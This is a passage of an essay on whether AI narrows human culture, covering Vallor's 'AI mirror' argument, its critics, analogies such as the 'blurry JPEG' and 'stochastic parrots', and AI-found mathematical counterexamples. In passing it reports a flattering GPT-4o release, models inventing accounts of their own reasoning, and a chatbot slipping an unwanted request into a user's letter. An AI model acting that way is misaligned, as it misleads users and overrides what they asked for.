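People often want to sound different from everyone else, so they have a reason to drop a phrase once it becomes common. Podcasters' use of "delve" fell after the word became known as a sign of AI. Bestvater and colleagues found a hint of a similar decline across the web. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the frequency of a group of words that AI overuses fell from 28.2 to 26.0 per 10,000 words between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The construction "it's not just X, it's Y" also became less common. But em dashes, another well-known sign, rose from 8.6 to 11.2. Developers may have changed how their models write, so we can't conclude from these figures that writers were avoiding the words. Even if they were, avoiding a few well-known phrases wouldn't bring back the opinions or customs that AI text leaves out.

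Uniform language might also help people combine ideas. Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, argues that AI makes work within a field more alike but also translates specialist ideas into terms that outsiders understand. For instance, Alzheimer's researchers might notice that a compound proposed by an AI system shares a component with one for cancer. Ghafouri predicts that diversity will fall at first and then recover as people make such connections, but only if they treat AI output as raw material instead of simply accepting it. The paper proposes a framework and doesn't test this prediction, which also depends on specialists continuing to produce distinct ideas worth combining.

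Culture evolves as people produce new variants, pass them on and select which to keep. In *Machine Culture* (2023), Brinkmann and colleagues argue that machines now take part in all three. Recommender systems affect selection, chatbots affect what people pass on, and AlphaGo produced new ways of playing Go, which professional players then studied and built on. So whether AI narrows culture depends partly on the kind of system.

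New reporting and research add material that no earlier model could have learned from. In the copying model, a small amount of new material can make a large difference. If one answer in every hundred is completely new, and n = 100, diversity settles at about 0.67 instead of falling to zero, even if the developer keeps none of the old data. This works only if people keep investigating and someone can tell their work from copies. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* cites a study of American newspapers in summer 2025 that detected AI use in about 9% of articles. Most of these were in small local papers, which are also the most likely to send someone to report local stories firsthand.

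## The philosophical case for calling AI a mirror or a distortion

Suppose a town council asks a chatbot what its closed cinema could become, and it suggests an arts centre, a food hall or flats. Other towns have tried all three, and many web pages describe the results. Shannon Vallor, whose book *The AI Mirror* came out in 2024, would say that the council has looked into a mirror and seen what towns have already done. She would worry that the council will mistake this for everything a town could do.

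### Vallor's argument

In her inaugural lecture at Edinburgh, *In a Mirror, Dimly*, Vallor compares an AI model to a mirror. The learning algorithm corresponds to the glass, the data that people have produced to the light, and the model's answers to the reflection. The match isn't exact, because light doesn't change glass the way training data change a model. But she thinks that in both cases what comes back depends on what people put in.

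She then argues that "a reflection of a mind is not a mind," any more than a reflected flame burns. In her view, a model sounds thoughtful because the people who wrote its training text were thinking. In her interview with New Humanist, she supported this with a mistake that models were making in 2024. When asked how to take a goat across a river in a boat, they suggested several needless trips, apparently because the question resembled a famous puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage.

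If models only repeat patterns, they can only extend the past. *The AI Mirror* (Smith and Bakiner, 2025), a review of Vallor's book of the same name, quotes her description of AI as "literally built to conserve the patterns of the past". When Vallor asked language models for styles of art that nobody had invented yet, they suggested bio-sculpture and multisensory art, which both already exist.

According to van Bussel (2025), in *AI as a Mirror*, Vallor takes from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset the idea that human beings are always making themselves. If people rely on a record of what they have been to decide what they can be, they are "surrendering every hope of making ourselves more than what we have already been" (quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror*). They also get less practice at thinking. In her lecture, Vallor compares an AI answer to a robot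 catapulted onto a mountain top. Someone who rides up on its back learns nothing that would help them climb the next mountain. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, considers the contrast between backward-looking prediction and forward-looking imagination Vallor's most original claim.

Vallor says that AI systems magnify the patterns in their data and often bend them further, like a funhouse mirror. Peng and colleagues used the same comparison for their digital twins. As an example, Vallor's lecture included pictures of chief executives from the image generator Stable Diffusion, none of which showed a woman. In the abstract of a 2022 talk, also called *The AI Mirror*, she warned that the metaphor can mislead because it suggests that AI captures our humanity, whereas a mirror doesn't show smell, fear or hope.

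The mirror and distortion readings are therefore compatible. A curved mirror shows your own face with the wrong proportions. Both readings assume that what the models reflect is human. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) rejects this assumption and concludes that language models produce a "Machine Culture" of their own. Some evidence fits this, such as the chatbots that moved students' essays into a region where no student's essay had been. But a mirror with one bend in it also changes every face in the same way, so a consistent style doesn't prove a separate origin.

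### What her reviewers dispute

Several reviewers like the metaphor but doubt that it supports all the conclusions Vallor draws from it. Story (2024), in *Review of The AI Mirror*, points out that people have always used devices to look at themselves, including rituals, memoirs and historical novels. Each has its own value; a memoir, for instance, can show what people felt, while a chronicle records only what they did. Story wants to hear more about what AI might show us that the older devices can't.

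Vallor does discuss a good use of mirrors. Smith and Bakiner describe her interest in Prudentia, the Roman figure of practical wisdom, who holds a mirror so that she can learn from what lies behind her. Vallor writes, "Learning from experience is not the same as repeating it." A reviewer in the magazine Comment agrees, but objects that she never explains how to tell this useful way of looking back from the harmful kind. This is a serious gap, because a resident with a brilliant plan for the cinema will also have started from things other people have done.

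In *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, Hudson (2025) questions Vallor's claim that AI can't enter what the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called the *space of reasons*, where people ask one another to justify what they say. Sellars required a speaker to be able to give a justification, and Hudson thinks that language models can. His example, the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, is weak because ELIZA made people feel understood, which is not the same as giving them reasons. Vallor can also reply, as she argues in her lecture, that a model asked how it reached an answer may give a plausible but invented account. That is a good reason to distrust what models report about themselves, but it matters less when readers can check the justification, as they can with a proof.

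Story also expects people to outgrow their confusion about chatbots. Arthur Conan Doyle believed in photographs of fairies, but people have since learned what a photograph can and can't prove. They may well outgrow the belief that a chatbot has a mind in the same way. That wouldn't end chatbots' influence, though, since flattering advice swayed people just as much when it was labeled as coming from an AI.

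Van Bussel's main complaint is about power. Vallor wants engineers and executives to cultivate virtues such as honesty and humility, but an engineer of excellent character still works for a company that has to satisfy its shareholders. Van Bussel suggests that antitrust action or worker ownership might achieve more. This objection is compatible with the mirror argument, but it directs attention to the people who decide how AI distorts what it reflects.

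### Models as markets, photocopiers and parrots

Unlike an ordinary mirror, a market price affects what it reflects, so it is in one respect a better comparison for AI. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) places language models in a family that includes writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have gathered, through summaries that are *lossy*, meaning they leave out details that can't be recovered from the summary alone.

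A baker who sees the price of flour rise buys less of it, which then affects the price. The baker doesn't need to know whether a drought or a war caused the increase. But a summary such as a price can omit details that cause trouble. Before the 2008 financial crisis, as Farrell and colleagues recount, central banks guided policy by a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where instability was building up. Similarly, if chatbots rarely mention a local custom, people who rely on them will encounter it less often and may let it lapse.

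On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. That supports the mirror reading's claim about where the content comes from and the distortion reading's claim that summarising changes it, but it leaves open how the content will change. Farrell and colleagues recall that Max Weber feared markets and bureaucracies would make life uniform, while John Stuart Mill hoped that trade would expose people to other ways of living. They think that models could do either. A model is most accurate about what is common in its data, which supports Weber's fear, but people could also have models with different perspectives debate one another. Print and markets became safer partly because people worked for a long time to establish peer review, libel law and deposit insurance.

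The comparison helps us work out what to look for, but not how large any effect will be. Farrell and colleagues also sharply distinguished these technologies from intelligent agents, a distinction that has blurred now that developers run models as agents on long research problems. *Against 'softmaxing' culture* (2025) goes further and attributes the models' tendency to favour frequent expressions over rare ones to their probabilistic logic. This is too hasty, because the suppression of rare expressions comes mainly from sampling settings and preference training, not from learning to predict text.

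The writer Ted Chiang compares language models to a photocopier in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). In 2013, a German construction company copied a floor plan whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13. To save space, the photocopier had stored one label and used it for each similar-looking patch. The wrong numbers were printed sharply, so readers had no blur to warn them of the error. Chiang argues that a language model compresses the web in a comparable way and fills the gaps with plausible text, so we should expect it to make things up. Kalai and Vempala's proof about facts that appear only once makes this argument precise.

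Chiang also said it would count against the analogy if models began to write text good enough to train new models, because a compressed photograph gets worse each time it is saved again. By that standard the analogy now applies only in part. Developers routinely use existing models to write training examples, but they select and check that text, and unselected output can still degrade a model. His arithmetic example is also dated. GPT-3 could not reliably add five-digit numbers, which Chiang took as a sign that it had only a superficial grasp of arithmetic. Yet he explained in the same essay that compression might lead to a deeper grasp, because the shortest way to store a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store those.

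Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, compare a language model to a parrot that combines pieces of language by probability, with no access to what they mean. They add that readers supply the missing meaning, because we automatically imagine a speaker with intentions behind any fluent text. They also argue that training data overrepresents some groups' language, and this argument would hold even if models understood every word. GPT-2's developers, for instance, chose web pages that Reddit users had linked to, at a time when 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Another well-known dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which removed pornography but probably also pages by and for gay people.

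### Whether a model can return only the past

"All an AI mirror can reflect is the past," Vallor told New Humanist. The mathematical results of 2026 are a hard test of this claim, because a proof of something nobody had proved before can't be a copy of an earlier proof.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the number is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved this by finding ever larger arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number.

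Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, checked and simplified the proof. The grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems, each behaving like a regular lattice of points in many dimensions. These systems contain a great many numbers of absolute value 1, and adding one of them to a point moves it exactly one unit. The proof projects the lattice points within a bounded region onto a plane, where each of these moves becomes a pair of points one unit apart. In the simplified version ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed value above zero refutes Erdős's conjecture.

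Most of the parts of the model's argument already existed. Other mathematicians had found a similar way to produce the special numbers, and had used the same sort of infinite sequence to pack spheres and design codes. Alon and colleagues say the new step was to let the complexity of the number system grow without limit. The model wrote in its reasoning that this complexity might be a source of counterexamples as well as an annoyance, and added, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Perhaps most experts believed the conjecture, in which case the model was not following the majority view in its training text.

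A defender of Vallor could reply that the pieces of the solution were already in the literature. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It describes how a team later gave the problem to a group of agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the agents had arrived at the central structure of the same solution. The team chose the problem knowing that a solution existed, but the run does suggest that more than one model could find it. Mathematicians, however, had the same literature for years and didn't find it. They also combine known ideas in their own work, so if a new combination counts as a reflection of the past, most published mathematics is a reflection, and the claim no longer identifies anything special about AI.

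Another case is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map defined by polynomials can be reversed by another such map. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Vallor is right that a reflected flame gives no heat, but a proof written by a model is still a proof. The comparison with a mirror can't settle the further question of whether the model has a mind, because it assumes from the start that the model is only a reflection.

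Training on checkable rewards helps to explain how a model can depart from its sources. Suppose that a mathematics problem has two known approaches. In the training text, 99% of attempts use the usual one, which works 10% of the time, and 1% use an obscure one, which works 90% of the time. A developer has the model make many attempts, keeps only those that a program has verified, and trains the next version to match them. Each round multiplies the odds of the obscure approach by nine, so its share rises from 1% to 8%, then 45%, then 88%. The model began with the human record, but what pushed it away from the usual approach was whether the answers were correct. (The disproof alone can't tell us how much OpenAI's model owed to training of this kind.)

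This works only where something can check the answer. No program can verify that a cinema should become a theatre, or that a eulogy does justice to the person who died. For such questions developers rely on human text and human approval, and chatbots often converge on familiar answers. So Vallor's claim about the past is wrong as a limit on what models can do, but it is a fair warning about what they tend to do when nobody can define success in advance. Her point about practice also holds, because it concerns the people who use the models. If deliberating is a skill that weakens without practice, a town that lets a chatbot do its deliberating will get worse at it, even when the chatbot's suggestions are new and good.

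According to *AI & relationships*, a blog post on the book, Vallor also accepts that AI can break existing patterns to some degree, but she denies that it can express anything or remake itself the way an artist does when abandoning an old style. The theorems don't refute her view. How much this matters depends on the text, since a widow might reasonably want a eulogy to express its author's feelings, while nobody needs that from a proof.

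### Majorities that contradict themselves

Both readings depend on there being some human thought for a model to reflect or distort. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed why such thought is harder to define than it sounds. Suppose three residents agree that the council should buy the cinema if, and only if, the roof is sound and the town can afford it.

| Resident | Roof is sound | Town can afford it | Council should buy it |
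|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Ana | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each resident's views are consistent, but the majority views contradict each other. Most residents think the roof is sound, most think the town can afford the building, and most think the council shouldn't buy it, even though everyone agrees that the council should buy it if the first two are true. A chatbot that gave the majority answer to every question, as preference training encourages, would contradict itself. A chatbot that matched the residents' proportions on each question separately would say yes two-thirds of the time to each of the first two questions and one-third of the time to the third, and about 48% of its sets of answers would be inconsistent. Another 7% would say no to everything, which is consistent but is nobody's opinion.

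List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this is a general problem. No procedure can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, treat all people alike, treat all questions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. A model that presents one coherent view of the cinema therefore has to depart from the majority view on at least one question, and its developer's choices help determine which.

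A defender of the mirror reading can say that a good mirror would show three residents rather than one average townsperson. A chatbot could avoid the contradiction by describing all three positions, or by answering every question as Ben would. But many users want one recommendation, and the residents as a group have none that follows from what most of them believe.

### Baselines that disagree

The text, the population and the truth can give different baselines for a model's answers, even to a single question. Suppose that the rent rise caused the cinema's closure, and that 50% of residents blame the rent, 30% streaming, 10% parking and 10% the flood. Suppose also that 20% of the web pages blame the rent, 55% streaming, 15% parking and 10% the flood. The table shows the percentage of each chatbot's answers that would have to change to match each baseline.

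| Chatbot | Web pages | Residents | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the web pages | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Copies the residents | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Always blames the rent | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Always blames the flood | 90 | 90 | 100 |

Each of the first three chatbots is perfect by one standard and distorted by the other two. The last chatbot does badly on every standard in the table, so distortion is not only a matter of opinion. The grammar correction that reversed a student's argument fails in the same way, because it matched neither what the student wrote nor what the student asked for.

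Choosing a baseline is often a moral decision. Vallor mentions in her lecture that an image generator Google had tuned to correct for bias produced racially diverse Nazis. For a picture of a German soldier in 1943, the historical record is the obvious standard. For a picture of a chief executive, a developer might match photographs on the web, the people who now hold the job, or the population they could come from. A company that matches current chief executives will show mostly men and can call this accurate. If it matches the wider population instead, it can say it doesn't want to tell girls that the job isn't for them. Google's mistake was to apply the same correction to requests that needed different standards.

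Standards also change with time. Bender and colleagues cite the #MeToo movement, which changed many people's views of what sexual behaviour is acceptable. A model trained on older text would faithfully reflect the earlier norms, and technology built on it could hold those norms in place, a risk they call *value-lock*. They conclude that bias can only be measured relative to a particular social context. The same is true of their own claim that web text overrepresents dominant views. Their baseline is the general population, which a developer who wanted a model of expert opinion could reasonably reject.

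### People who change when described

Unlike a mountain in a photograph, people can change in response to how they are depicted. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a *looping effect*. His best-known example was multiple personality. As doctors diagnosed it more often and described it in more detail, patients came to behave in ways that fitted the descriptions, which doctors then revised.

Looping effects can mislead anyone who tests a model's accuracy. Suppose a chatbot tells people that 70% of the town would rather watch films at home, when the true figure is 50%. Some residents read this and give up on the cinema, and the true figure rises to 60%. The chatbot's error has halved although the chatbot hasn't changed. An auditor who first tested it at this point would find a fairly good mirror and miss that it had changed residents' preferences. An accurate chatbot could also become inaccurate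 if its description insulted residents and they formed a film club in response.

*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) suggests that AI may be starting a loop in how people understand thinking. The paper defines LLMorphism as the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model. This belief can arise by analogy, since people who see a program talk like a person may infer that a person thinks like the program. It can also arise through vocabulary, as words such as "prompting", "training data" and "hallucination" become ordinary ways to describe what goes on in our heads. Earlier generations likewise described the mind in terms borrowed from hydraulics, clockwork and computers.

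The inference is invalid, as Capraro says, because two systems can produce similar sentences by different means. He accepts that people predict, imitate and recombine, and objects only when someone treats these similarities as a full account of the mind. The consequences he lists are worrying. An employer who thinks of staff as producers of text may find them easier to replace, and a doctor may attend to what patients say and overlook how they look. But he presents these as hypotheses and acknowledges there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has. He also expects resistance from people such as nurses and psychotherapists, who constantly see in their work that there is more to people than language.

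If he is right, believing the mirror reading could make it truer. People who see their opinions as mere pattern completion might stop asking whether they have good reasons for them.

### When influence is learning

Vallor's critics and defenders mostly treat the person and the machine as separate. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers questioned that boundary in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that if Otto always carries the notebook, consults it easily and trusts it without hesitation, it is part of his mind.

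If a chatbot could be part of someone's thinking in this way, that person's thinking without it would be a poor baseline for undistorted thought. An accountant might get different answers without paper, but we don't say that the paper distorts the arithmetic. Part of a mind can still be unreliable, however. Otto's notebook could contain the wrong address, just as his own memory could have.

A chatbot also differs from Otto's notebook, which he wrote himself and which stays the same overnight. A company can change a chatbot's instructions or replace its model while users are asleep, as OpenAI did when it released and then withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. If someone trusted a chatbot enough for it to become part of their mind, the company could alter that mind without asking. A user who checks every answer is safer, but under Clark and Chalmers's conditions the chatbot is then a tool,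 not part of the user's mind.

Everything we learn from a teacher comes from outside, so an outside source alone can't distinguish distortion from learning. A more promising test is whether people can examine the reasons for a change and then use what they have gained for themselves. The mathematicians who read the unit distance proof pass this test easily. They checked each step and replaced a part that the model had made needlessly difficult with a simpler argument. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports that one of them, Will Sawin, then raised the exponent from barely above 1 to 1.014. The new interest in the problem also encouraged Senger to publish his own unfinished attempt at a related question, which he had worked on mostly from 2015 to 2021.

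Writers who used the autocomplete with a hidden slant do worse on this test, since most of them didn't notice the slant and so couldn't allow for it. Many cases fall in between. A podcaster who picks up "meticulous" from a chatbot hasn't examined any reasons, but nobody needs reasons to adopt a word, so calling this a distortion seems excessive. Someone who is persuaded by a false statistic has responded to a reason, though a bad one, and probably feels as if they have learned something.

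The test can also give different results for the same help at different stages of life. Chiang argues that students have to write unoriginal essays before they can write original ones. A chatbot's draft might save an experienced councillor an hour but keep a student from learning to write. Vallor thinks designers could do more to protect such skills by building systems that ask questions and point out unexplored options, instead of supplying an answer at once as most now do.

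A single conversation can contain both kinds of influence. Suppose a chatbot tells a resident about a nearby town that leased its cinema to a cooperative. The resident reads the cooperative's accounts, finds them convincing and decides the council should do the same. The chatbot then drafts a letter to the council and ends it with a call for further consultation. The resident doesn't want this, but signs the letter without noticing it.
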